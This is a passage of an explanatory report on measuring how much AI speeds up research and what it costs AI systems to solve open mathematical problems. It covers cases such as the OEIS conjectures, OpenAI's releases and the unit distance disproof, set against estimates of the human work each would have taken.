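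Anthropic has since published a comparable claim about people working with AI. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, six two-person teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Expert graders estimated that the resulting plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5.

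At eight hours a day, the graders' estimate of 72.5 days is 580 hours, compared with 32 person-hours for each team. That is an 18-fold gain if the graders were counting one person's days, and 36-fold if they meant a team of two. The 72.5 days is again a judgment based on finished work, and all six teams had AI, so there was no comparison group without it. The plans were also not tested on real plants. The exercise provides better evidence about expertise than about speed, because two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one.

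An outside partner gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model found four of the problem's five key insights. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement them. That estimate drew on people's work on a simplified version of the problem, but nobody had timed a person on the full version.

Checking a model's work is easy to forget because it often happens after the model has produced something impressive. The Mythos Preview card describes a session in which the model wrote an illustrated tutorial on programming AI chips. The user caught four factual errors and kept finding errors after twice asking the model to check its facts.

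### Comparing newer tools with older ones

A cheaper kind of trial has some people do a task with the latest model and others do the same task with an older one, so no one has to give up AI. METR's pilot with Fable 5 used this design, and its result implies an uplift of about 1.8 over Opus 4.6.

Fifty tasks that take about an hour each would cost $7,500 per model at $150 an hour, or up to $22,500 with three people per task. METR paid the developers in its 2025 trial about $74,000 in total. Each person should do a given task only once, since they would be much faster the second time. The tasks should also have clear answers so they are cheap to grade, but this favors the newer model because AI developers tend to train models on that kind of work.

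The result is the gain from one model to the next, and combining these gains since 2022 is difficult. Three successive gains of 1.5x would multiply to about 3.4x if the work stayed the same. But once a model can do a task almost instantly, people move on to other tasks, and a gain on the old ones is worth less. A possible remedy is to time people with current tools on tasks that people were timed doing unaided years ago. METR's time-horizon tasks are obvious candidates, but current models can do many of them alone, so the trial would measure little of what the person adds.

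METR is also considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to work without AI. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. This would stop people from holding back particular tasks. However, the most enthusiastic AI users would be even less likely to sign up, and random differences between developers would make the result less precise.

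Surveys could come closer to experiments if the answers had consequences for respondents. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR suggests repeating the question with a real chance that respondents lose access, and also asking employers, since they receive most of the benefit. It also recommends asking managers how much more value their staff produce, because managers decide whether the tools are worth paying for.

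## What it costs AI to solve an open mathematical problem

Mathematics offers the best public figures on what AI research costs, because computers can check many of the proofs and some developers have disclosed how many problems their systems tried as well as how many they solved. Published prices run from about $10 for a conjecture about a sequence of whole numbers to millions of dollars for the Navier–Stokes proof. Most of these prices exclude the problems the AI failed to solve, so the full cost per success is higher, often at least ten times higher.

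### A few hundred dollars per solved problem

AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, searches for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, drafts a proof, Lean reports the errors, and the model tries again. In the most capable version, ten copies of the model share a pool of partial proofs, a cheaper model ranks these proofs, and a specialized prover called AlphaProof tries to fill their gaps.

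Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran this version on 353 open problems from a catalog of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, at a cost of "a few hundred dollars per problem". (By the catalog's numbering it solved seven, because two of the problems have two parts.)

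The price covers only solved problems. To compare designs, Tsoukalas and colleagues reran four versions of the agent on the nine problems they already knew it could solve. They tried the simplest version 100 times on each problem, sorted the attempts into batches, and calculated the cost of each successful batch as everything spent on its attempts before the first proof appeared. The result includes some failed attempts at those nine problems, but nothing for the 344 problems that the system never solved. They acknowledge this, calling the search for tractable problems "itself a significant computational investment".

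The system tried 353 problems and solved nine, so the cost per solution includes the cost of working on about 39 problems. If every problem cost $300, each solution would cost about $11,800. But the system gave up on a problem only after 3,000 rounds of work, so failures probably cost more than successes. If each failure cost $1,000 and each success still cost $300, the cost per solution would be about $38,500. The main cost comparison leaves out AlphaProof's own computing as a minor item of about $60 per problem, but even that comes to roughly $2,400 per solution if the system used AlphaProof equally on all 353 problems.

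Averaging only over successes also leaves out the cost of problems on which every run failed. *h1* (2026), a study of a different proving agent, averages the same way. All 16 of its runs on one of the nine Erdős problems ended in software errors, so the cost of solving that problem is undefined and the averages exclude what those runs cost. The study does count them in its success rates.

*Eureka* (2026), which describes a public proof-finding service, instead counts every failed attempt and reports $0.17 in token charges per problem on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. Including failures barely changes this figure because the service solved 670 of the 672 problems, but it can greatly raise the price on open problems, where most attempts fail.

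### Failures can cost more than successes

Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran their system on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work on sequences of whole numbers, and it proved 44. In correspondence with Adamczewski, reported in *OEIS Open* (2026), they later estimated that the solved conjectures cost about $10 each on average, and up to about $50 for the hardest few.

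Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, gave the same conjectures to three general-purpose models with simple tools and a limit of $50 per conjecture. Agents usually stopped when they had an answer or had spent the $50. In the last column of the table, every failure is therefore assumed to have cost the full $50.

| Model | Conjectures solved | Average cost of a solved conjecture | Cost per success, with failures |
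|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | $10 | $127 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | $6 | $148 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | $9 | $186 |

Counting failures multiplies the prices by 13 to 25. GPT-5.5 looks cheapest when only solved conjectures are counted, but Opus 4.8 costs less per success once failures are included, because it fails less often.

Additional solutions cost more than the average. The share of conjectures solved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. At $200 per conjecture, Adamczewski expects the best models to solve about 216 of the 492, compared with 147 for Opus 4.8 at $50. If every unsolved conjecture uses its full budget, spending on failures rises from $17,250 to $55,200, so the 69 extra solutions cost at least $550 each. Some of the improvement comes from newer models, so extra spending on the same model would buy even less.

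These prices are for fairly obscure mathematics. One prolific mathematician proposed 37% of the conjectures, and for 47% of them the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no outside links or references. Adamczewski thinks most had received little attention, so $127 is not a good estimate of the cost of solving a problem that specialists have worked on for decades.

### Ten results and an unknown number of failures

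The problems in OpenAI's August 2026 release were much better known. They included questions about sphere packing, the difficulty of computing certain functions, and the lattice problems behind some new forms of cryptography. The $2,000 OpenAI reported covers the ten problems its model solved, but it is priced at a different model's rate. It may or may not include failed attempts at those ten.

This cost excludes spending on problems that stayed unsolved. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said that the company had tried other major problems without success, though it had not spent a lot on each. The only public count of attempted problems is a rumor, relayed by theHigherGeometer (2026) on a social network for mathematicians, that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems".

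If that is right and each problem cost $200, the whole effort cost $100,000, or $10,000 per result. If each problem cost $2,000, as Willison reads the announcement, the cost would be $100,000 per result. The two readings differ by a factor of ten, but the unknown number of failures could matter more, since with 500 attempts each result would cost 50 times the price of a single attempt.

Much of the cost of solving open problems lies in finding the right ones. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic later gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable 5, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and reported after 24 hours that it had solved five. OpenAI had already picked out these ten as problems an AI system could solve, so Fable's success rate of 50%, compared with a rumored 2%, does not mean that it was 25 times as good. Alpöge did not have to pay for OpenAI's search, so the cost of repeating a discovery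 with another model is a poor estimate of what the original discovery cost.

### 372 results from 4,000 problems

For its October release, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used computing equivalent to "roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking", according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

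That average is for results, not attempts, and OpenAI's announcement does not convert it into dollars. ChatGPT Pro is sold by subscription, so three hours of use has no list price. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer guessed in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that three hours means 1 million to 20 million tokens, or "very very roughly" $100 to $1,000. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, that many tokens would cost $50 to $1,000, so their estimate is reasonable but still uncertain by a factor of ten.

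If each of the 4,000 attempts cost $100 to $1,000 at list prices, OpenAI's total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 for each of the 372 results. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI describes 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. Counting only the 234 or so full solutions, the cost per result was about $1,700 to $17,000.

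This calculation assumes that a failure costs as much as a success. Failures may cost more, because an agent can stop once it has a proof but may otherwise continue until it reaches a limit. In Adamczewski's tests, failures that used the full $50 cost at least five times as much as the average success. Failures could be cheaper, however, if the agent gives up early when it finds no way forward.

| Cost of a failure compared with a success | Cost per result | Cost per full solution |
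|---|---|---|
| Half | $590–$5,900 | $930–$9,300 |
| The same | $1,100–$10,800 | $1,700–$17,000 |
| Five times | $5,000–$50,000 | $7,900–$79,000 |

The middle row is a sensible default, but evidence from OEIS Open makes the bottom row more plausible than the top one. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the total computing used on all 4,000 problems.

The unit of output is also debatable. Dividing by 722 papers instead of 372 groups would roughly halve the price for the same mathematics. A single price also counts a special case of a minor conjecture the same as any of the three or more results that Leech and colleagues consider worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics.

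One of those major results, a new limit on where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, may have cost far more than the average. The result is a step toward the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues report OpenAI's statement that it did not come from the company's standard procedure, and they infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. If it used as many tokens as the Navier–Stokes proof, it alone would raise the average cost of the 372 results by about $17,500.

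### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI has not disclosed an itemized cost for the Navier–Stokes effort. The $6.5 million estimate is based on the 130 billion output tokens that OpenAI reported. The company gave no separate token count for the Lean version of the proof, which took GPT-6 Astra another 17 hours.

The 130 billion tokens include more than the successful argument. OpenAI assigned some groups of agents to prove that fluid motion stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. It then used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. An abandoned approach may have supplied an idea that the final proof needed, so it is hard to say which work failed.

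The agents used another 170 billion tokens on other problems, including the remaining Millennium Prize Problems. Counting those tokens toward Navier–Stokes would raise its cost to $15 million, which Willison calculated for the whole effort. But the other work produced a proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on that proof for about 50 hours. If all 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents ran for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 150,000 tokens an hour. At that rate, the Euler proof would have cost roughly $37,000.

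Because of the Euler proof, OpenAI decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. It then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof to work from. The cost of the Euler proof, a result in its own right, is therefore also part of the cost of the Navier–Stokes result. Moving the agents also limited the cost of failures, because OpenAI stopped paying for work on less promising problems.

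Even without the other problems, the run used 6,500 times as many tokens as the upper estimate for an average October result. "The cost of an open problem" is therefore not a very useful quantity without some description of the problem.

### Choosing, checking and reading

These prices exclude the cost of choosing the problems. For the OEIS conjectures, Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 2,649 candidates and had Gemini select 500 that were interesting, not famous, and suitable for automated proof. Eight were excluded for technical reasons. The selection was probably cheap, but it raised the success rate, so a random OEIS conjecture would probably cost more to solve.

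Somebody also has to confirm that a problem is really open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses an AI-assisted review that produced 13 positive outcomes from 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open in a database. It warns that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because some of the 13 were existing solutions that the AI had found in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 were open. The same caution applies to any list as long as OpenAI's, which has 4,000 entries.

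Checking can cost more than the search when proofs are written in ordinary language. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a DeepMind study, apparently the same review, in which experts graded 200 candidate solutions and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct". At that rate, experts read about 15 candidates for each good one. If each candidate takes two hours at $150 an hour, checking costs about $4,600 per valid result. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so this estimate is probably too high for current work.

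Lean removes most of this cost by rejecting invalid proofs automatically, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. AlphaProof Nexus proved two Erdős problems under one interpretation of "density", a measure of how common a set of numbers is. The problems' wording was ambiguous, and the system had to prove both again after people corrected it. The choice of checking software can also change results slightly, as when a second checker reduced Opus 4.8's total on the OEIS conjectures from 147 to 144.

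Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Counting only the results with Lean proofs, the cost at equal prices for all attempts would be about $2,600 to $25,600 per result. This count is too strict as an estimate of valid results, since a proof without a Lean version may be sound, but the range is the cost of a result that a reader can check by computer.

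By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Removing three results from 372 raises the average cost by less than 1%. The labor of finding the errors is a larger cost, and none of OpenAI's figures include it. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics, so human proofs would also incur some of this cost.

The largest omitted cost may be readers' time. Henry Yuen, who spent years working on the subject of one of the August results, thought he might need an afternoon to check its calculations and would still not know why the approach made sense. At $150 an hour, having a specialist spend four hours on each of the 722 October papers would cost about $430,000. Some are very long, including one of 199 pages. If each paper takes a week, the total is about $4.3 million, more than the upper estimate for all the computing.

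OpenAI seems to recognize the problem. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which accompanied three more results on October 26, calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organize groups to understand the manuscripts.

Counting all of this reading time against the AI would be unfair, because mathematicians have to read human proofs too. But a human author usually understands the proof, can answer questions about it, and has often explained it to colleagues before publication. A fair comparison would count only the extra time readers need when there is no such author, which nobody has measured.

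### Does training belong in the price?

The prices also leave out the cost of developing the model. thezvi argued that the $2,000 for the August results should include part of the cost of developing Astra. That cost belongs in an average cost, which spreads all the spending over everything the model produces, but not in a marginal cost, which is the extra cost of one more result.

A laboratory deciding whether to try another conjecture should use the marginal cost, because it has already paid for training and will not get that money back by leaving the conjecture alone. For the Navier–Stokes proof, the marginal cost is the computing and staff time that OpenAI could have used for something else. OpenAI was training the model for general use, and was still training it when the proof appeared.

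Average cost is more relevant to someone deciding whether to build such a system, but there is no obvious way to divide the cost of training among a model's uses. If a model costs $1 billion to train, charging all of it to the 372 October results adds $2.7 million to each. If mathematics accounts for a thousandth of the model's use, charging only that share adds $2,700 to each. The second figure is more sensible for a general-purpose model, but a share based on use would change whenever new customers started using the model.

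The case for including training costs is stronger when a developer builds a system mainly to prove theorems, as with AlphaProof, which has few uses outside mathematics. Yet when Tsoukalas and colleagues reran the nine Erdős problems, their simplest agent solved all of them using only Gemini and Lean, although at higher cost on the hardest ones. Someone repeating the work could therefore avoid AlphaProof's training cost. DeepMind could not have known this when it planned the project, because simple agents performed poorly on competition problems at the time.

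Adding a share of training costs to an estimate based on API prices also risks counting those costs twice. A developer that hopes to make a profit has to recover its training costs from customers, so its list prices may already include part of them. A university that pays $1,000 for tokens can treat that as its full computing cost, however much the developer spent on the model. Training should be a separate item only if the rest of the estimate uses the developer's own cost of running the model.

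## How much human work an unsolved problem would have taken

Comparing AI with human labor on a problem requires both the cost of the AI's solution and the replacement cost, which is what it would have cost people to solve the problem. If nobody had solved it before the AI did, there is no human solution to price. The comparison then needs a counterfactual estimate of when people would have found the answer without AI and how much more work they would have done first.

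### Why past effort is the wrong price

A crude way to price the human work is to guess how many hours people have already spent on a problem and multiply by a wage. Suppose that 1,000 mathematicians have each spent 200 hours on a famous problem. That makes 200,000 hours, or 100 researcher-years, which cost $30 million at METR's rate of $150 an hour. If an AI system then solved the problem, it would have done $30 million worth of work by this estimate.

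But the $30 million is what people spent on failed attempts before the AI system started. The system could save only the work that people would still have done, which might have been a month for the right person or several more lifetimes of work. Failed attempts on hard problems also often produce methods and partial results that mathematicians use elsewhere, so some of the money paid for those.

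The guess about how many hours a problem would have taken is also weak. A problem's age is easy to look up, but it doesn't show how much people worked on the problem. One 80-year-old problem may have occupied a whole field while another sat unread in an old paper. Researchers seldom publish failed attempts, so there is little record of them.

People who tried and failed to solve a problem would have needed more time than they spent, using the same approach. This is only a lower bound on the effort required, and it does not apply to someone who takes a different approach.

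### A model of the remaining effort

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on things nobody can observe. In the model, every researcher-year has the same unknown chance of solving the problem. A gamma distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate, can represent beliefs about that chance before anyone tries. Giving it a shape *a* and a rate *b* is like having already seen *a* successes in *b* researcher-years.

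After *E* researcher-years without a solution, *b* grows to *b* + *E*. The probability that another *x* researcher-years will also fail is

probability of further failure = ((b + E) / (b + E + x))^a

Setting this to one half gives the median further effort, the amount of work that has an even chance of being enough:

median further effort = (b + E)(2^(1/a) − 1)

The table uses *b* = 10 and *E* = 100, with a researcher-year priced at $300,000.

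| Shape *a* | Median further effort | Cost | Chance that 1,000 more researcher-years fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 researcher-years | $14 million | 1% |
| 1 | 110 researcher-years | $33 million | 10% |
| 0.5 | 330 researcher-years | $99 million | 31% |

A smaller *a* gives more weight to the possibility that the problem is nearly hopeless. The average is even more sensitive to *a* than the median is. It is 110 researcher-years when *a* is 2 but infinite for the other two values, because the nearly hopeless cases contribute so much to it. Anyone who quotes an "expected" amount of human work for an open problem is therefore assuming that such cases are rare.

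The problem itself cannot show which value of *a* is right, because the only evidence it provides is that 100 researcher-years produced no solution. That outcome has a probability of 30% if *a* is 0.5 and less than 1% if *a* is 2, which seems to favor the highest estimate, but the difference depends on *b*, which was also a guess. If *b* is 43 for the first row and 0.83 for the last, all three versions give a 9% chance of no solution after 100 researcher-years, yet the medians are still 59, 110 and about 300 researcher-years. Estimating *a* would require records of the hours spent on many comparable problems, both solved and unsolved, and mathematicians do not normally keep them.

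The model also treats all researcher-years as interchangeable. This assumption matters more than the choice of *a* in the best-documented case of an AI system solving a famous open problem.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős showed that a carefully scaled grid does slightly better than any fixed multiple of *n*. He conjectured that nothing does much better, meaning that for any fixed *ε* above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+*ε*) once *n* is large enough. He later offered a cash prize for solving the problem.

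On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by finding arbitrarily large sets of points with at least *n*^(1+*δ*) such pairs, for some fixed *δ* above zero. Erdős's construction had been essentially the best known for 80 years, and the best upper limit, proportional to *n*^(4/3), dated from 1984.

OpenAI reported how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing, but gave no cost in dollars. The newsletter Latent Space (2026) relayed speculation that the run had taken under 32 hours or cost under $1,000. AI Productivity's *GPT-Next Solves an 80-Year-Old Math Problem for Less Than $1,000* contrasted the rumored cost with the years of skilled work that serious mathematical research typically takes. Even if the rumor is right, the $1,000 excludes what OpenAI spent testing the model on other Erdős problems.

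Mathematicians had already tried to solve the unit distance problem. OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof, and nine of them published a simplified version with individual comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Noga Alon of Princeton University believes that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, along with many mathematicians in other areas. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), these efforts produced many papers but little improvement. Some work had gone unpublished. A week after the announcement, Senger (2026) released an unfinished attempt to lower the 1984 upper bound, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, because of the new interest in the subject.

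Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who runs the online catalog of Erdős problems, thinks most of this effort probably went into trying to prove the conjecture. The conjecture was false, so no amount of work could have proved it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had thought about the problem a little but had never thought of trying to disprove it.

In his comments for Alon and colleagues, Bloom lists four conditions that one person would have had to meet to find the counterexample. A good mathematician would have had to spend significant time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős repeatedly said was true, believe in generalizing Erdős's grid to other number systems, and know enough of a specialized branch of number theory to see that existing results could complete the disproof. If 1,000 mathematicians had met the first condition, and one in ten of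 them had met each of the others independently, only one would have met all four.

### Old tools in a new place

The AI proof starts from Erdős's construction, a grid that can be described with the Gaussian integers. These are the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Some distances occur very often in this grid, and rescaling turns one of them into the unit distance. The proof replaces the Gaussian integers with larger number systems that contain many more numbers of absolute value 1. Each such number is a step of length one in the plane, so more of them give more pairs of points one unit apart.

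An expert who tried this would naturally have picked one larger number system and taken more and more points from it. Will Sawin of Princeton explains in his comments that this gives exactly Erdős's old bound whichever system one picks, so nothing in the calculation suggests that changing systems will help. The AI proof instead keeps the size limit on the points fixed and uses a sequence of increasingly complex number systems. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly looked for a counterexample and considered systems of growing complexity, but he found the idea "very scary" and hard to control, and made no progress.

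The individual tools were already in the literature. Alon and colleagues trace the main ones to Golod and Shafarevich, who showed that suitable infinite sequences of number systems exist, and to later work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh and by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Other mathematicians had used such sequences to build error-correcting codes and pack spheres. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*).

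People improved the result almost at once. The example in the simplified proof has an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, which is just enough to disprove the conjecture. Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), which is about as long as OpenAI's original paper, raised the exponent to 1.014, and OpenAI's announcement already mentioned this figure. *Algorithmic exploration of the unit distance problem in the rational plane* (2026) cites a further paper on optimizing such bounds, which was available by June.

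Within a week, human researchers had adapted the method to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to refute a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture. That conjecture holds that a set of numbers cannot have both few distinct sums and few distinct products. Their counterexample uses real numbers, and the version for whole numbers remains open.

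### Decades of work or an overlooked approach?

The number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, had never heard of the problem before OpenAI solved it. She believes that if someone had assembled the same group a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's. But she sees no reason anyone would have assembled them. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) makes much the same argument about any single expert with the right background.

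Wood's claim is easy to make after seeing the answer. Tsimerman, who had tried the problem and failed, warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. Still, Sawin and others improved the result quickly, which suggests that the method was well within specialists' reach once they knew where to look.

Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance proof, the first hint is to look for a counterexample. In a rough version of his measure, a proof that needs *k* yes-or-no hints and then takes time *t* to reconstruct has difficulty 2^*k* + *t*, since an expert without the hints could try all 2^*k* combinations. He suspects that the unit distance proof needs fairly few hints, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010s solution of a related Erdős problem would have needed many more.

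These views imply very different replacement costs. If Wood is right and each of the nine experts would have needed two full weeks, the work would have taken 720 hours and cost $108,000 at $150 an hour. If they instead lacked five yes-or-no hints and had to spend two weeks on each of the 32 possible routes, the cost could reach about $3.5 million. The gamma model gives another estimate if *E* is set to zero, on the grounds that attempts to prove a false conjecture do not count as attempts to disprove it.

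| Assumption about the human alternative | Researcher-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nine experts know to seek this kind of counterexample | 0.36 | $108,000 |
| Past attempts do not count (*E* = 0, *a* = 1) | 10 | $3 million |
| The nine experts have to explore 32 routes | 12 | $3.5 million |
| All 100 past researcher-years count (*E* = 100, *a* = 1) | 110 | $33 million |

If the AI run did cost $1,000, the same work by people would have cost about 100 to 33,000 times as much. Nearly all of that range comes from the estimate of the human cost.

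The evidence favors the lower estimates of effort, because the people who know the proof best describe an approach that specialists had overlooked or abandoned early. But specialists can overlook an approach for a long time, so the AI system may have produced the counterexample decades sooner while saving only a few thousand hours of work on it. It also spared mathematicians the hours they would have kept spending on an impossible proof. Those hours belong in the replacement cost, but they don't measure how hard the counterexample was to find.

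Deciding which approaches are worth trying is also part of research. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, says the model devoted most of its recorded reasoning to constructing a counterexample, despite the common belief that none existed. Alon says it did what many excellent researchers had tried and failed to do. That is an achievement even if it does not convert into many hours of human work.

### The problems AI happens to solve

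The unit distance problem became a case to study because the model solved it, not because anyone had chosen it in advance as a test. The other problems in the same evaluation attracted no attention. This selection effect distorts the human side of the comparison as well as the AI side.

Suppose people estimate that each of 100 open problems would take 110 researcher-years to solve. Ten of them would actually take the right expert only one year each, and an AI system solves exactly those ten. Based on the estimates, the system has replaced 1,100 researcher-years of work, worth $330 million, but it has really replaced only ten, worth $3 million. The estimates could be right on average across all 100 problems and still be far too high for the ten that the system solved.

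Erdős problems vary widely in how much human work they would take to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of those AI has solved were obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten until Bloom's website revived them, and that the solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. They count the unit distance problem among the exceptions, along with two others about which many papers had been written.

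Some problems listed as open have already been solved. Quanta Magazine reports that on Christmas morning in 2025, two young enthusiasts posted an AI-generated proof for Erdős problem 333, which they believed was the first that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Of the 13 positive outcomes in Google DeepMind's review of 700 Erdős conjectures, four were new solutions and nine were existing solutions that had been forgotten. Those nine required only a literature search. Estimating the human labor for all 13 as if they were new discoveries would more than triple the number of results counted as needing new mathematics.

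One remedy is to choose the problems before any AI system tries them. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked 68 conjectures from a list of 652 open problems for their interest and apparent difficulty. A solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. GPT-6 Astra solved two within the standard budget of $300 per problem, and the other four models solved none.

Further attempts with larger budgets showed that a problem's apparent difficulty is only loosely related to its difficulty for AI. GPT-6 Astra solved one of the 68 conjectures in all six of its attempts. It also disproved a conjecture from 1931, probably the oldest open Erdős problem, in two of four attempts, while 172 completed attempts on 56 of the others produced nothing. This suggests that a problem's age is a poor measure of the work remaining.

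Leech and colleagues classify only 21% of the 372 results OpenAI released in October as counterexamples, so one cannot assume that AI succeeds mainly where people believed something false. Oversight could still explain many of the other results, since a proof can also rest on a known technique that nobody had thought to use.

Fixing the list of problems in advance prevents selective reporting from inflating AI's success rate. Estimating how many hours the problems would have taken people requires other evidence, which comes from three main sources.

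### Asking experts beforehand

The most direct method is to ask specialists, before anyone has solved a problem, how long it would take to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* did this for a benchmark of unsolved problems whose answers a computer program can check. Mathematicians contributed problems from their own research and estimated how many people had seriously tried each one. Their estimates ranged from two to four mathematicians for some problems to 50 to 100 for others.

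The contributors also guessed how long the mathematician most capable of solving the problem would need to work full time to have a 50% chance of success. The shortest guess was one to four weeks, and the longest was three to ten years. At $300,000 a year, the shortest would cost about $6,000 to $23,000 and the longest $900,000 to $3 million.

This question is well designed because it asks for a median, specifies the kind of person, and concerns future work. But the contributors generally warned that their guesses might be no better than noise. They also had to imagine the most capable person, whom they may never have met. For the unit distance problem, that person was probably a number theorist who had never heard of it, so a specialist in geometry might have based their guess on the wrong kind of mathematics.

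Even good estimates would tend to be too high for the problems that AI solves first, because experts will often have overestimated how difficult those problems were. A recent example shows how far off an expert can be. On April 16, 2026, Bloom put the unit distance problem on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, partly to show that not all Erdős problems were easy. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within a month or so.

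Experts have also had to revise other judgments about these problems. According to its change log, Epoch AI removed one problem because no solution would have been publishable on its own, another because it turned out not to be notable enough, and two more because their checking programs were unreliable. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates, very roughly, that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that the programs could verify. No amount of human work would solve those problems as stated, so a median time for the whole set means little unless it allows for them.

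Epoch AI has also had trouble deciding whether to credit people or AI with solving problems on the benchmark. In August, it marked a long-standing problem about a symmetry group called M23 as solved by people, because even the authors could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's. In September, it introduced a "human + AI" label for cases in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone. When people steer the AI, their hours should also count toward the cost of the AI route.

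The time estimates could still rank problems by difficulty, even if the hours are wrong. If they do, problems estimated to take a few weeks should be solved before those estimated to take several years. The set had fifty problems in July 2026, which should be enough to detect a strong relationship.

### How quickly conjectures fall

Another approach ignores a problem's details and looks at how long similar problems took. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal 2020), an analysis for the research project AI Impacts, recorded when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were posed and, where applicable, solved. The method accounted for conjectures that were still open, whose time to resolution was not yet known. The results closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of the conjectures remained open 117 years after being posed.

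On this curve, 62% of notable conjectures would still be open after 80 years, so the unit distance problem's age was not unusual and is weak evidence of exceptional difficulty. An exponential curve also implies that the median further wait is 117 years, however long a conjecture has already been open. In the gamma model, by contrast, each failed attempt lowers the expected chance of success.

Bergal's result can be reconciled with the model because Bergal measured calendar years and the model uses researcher-years. There are far more mathematicians today than two centuries ago. If a conjecture's chance of being resolved in a given year has stayed constant while the number of people working on it has grown, its chance per researcher-year must have declined.

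Converting the 117-year half-life into labor requires knowing how much researcher time goes into a problem each year, and that number is missing. If a problem receives a tenth of a researcher-year per calendar year, the total over 117 years is about 12 researcher-years, worth $3.5 million. If ten people work on it full time, the total is 1,170 researcher-years, worth $351 million.

Bergal lists several biases in the data. People may remember old conjectures more often if someone solved them, and they may consider a conjecture notable partly because it was hard. The curve rests on few data points for the conjectures that stayed open the longest, so it could easily be inaccurate there. The half-life is a reasonable starting point for estimating how many years AI has saved on a famous problem, but a poor one for obscure Erdős problems, which were never notable enough to be in the sample. It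 is also almost no help in estimating the hours of human work a problem would have taken.

### Problems with a known human solution

The third approach uses problems that people have already solved but not published. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, collects such problems from researchers' own work and gives them to AI systems. Someone could in principle record how long each problem took a person to solve, instead of estimating how long it would have taken.

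In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked each contributor to describe the problem's difficulty before the test, for instance by stating how long it had taken to solve. Contributors could discuss the problems with AI systems only under controlled conditions. The organizers ran four systems themselves, with no human help, and about 30 expert referees graded the 39 resulting solutions without knowing which system had written them.

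| Batch | Longest human proof allowed | Problems solved by at least one system |
|---|---|---|
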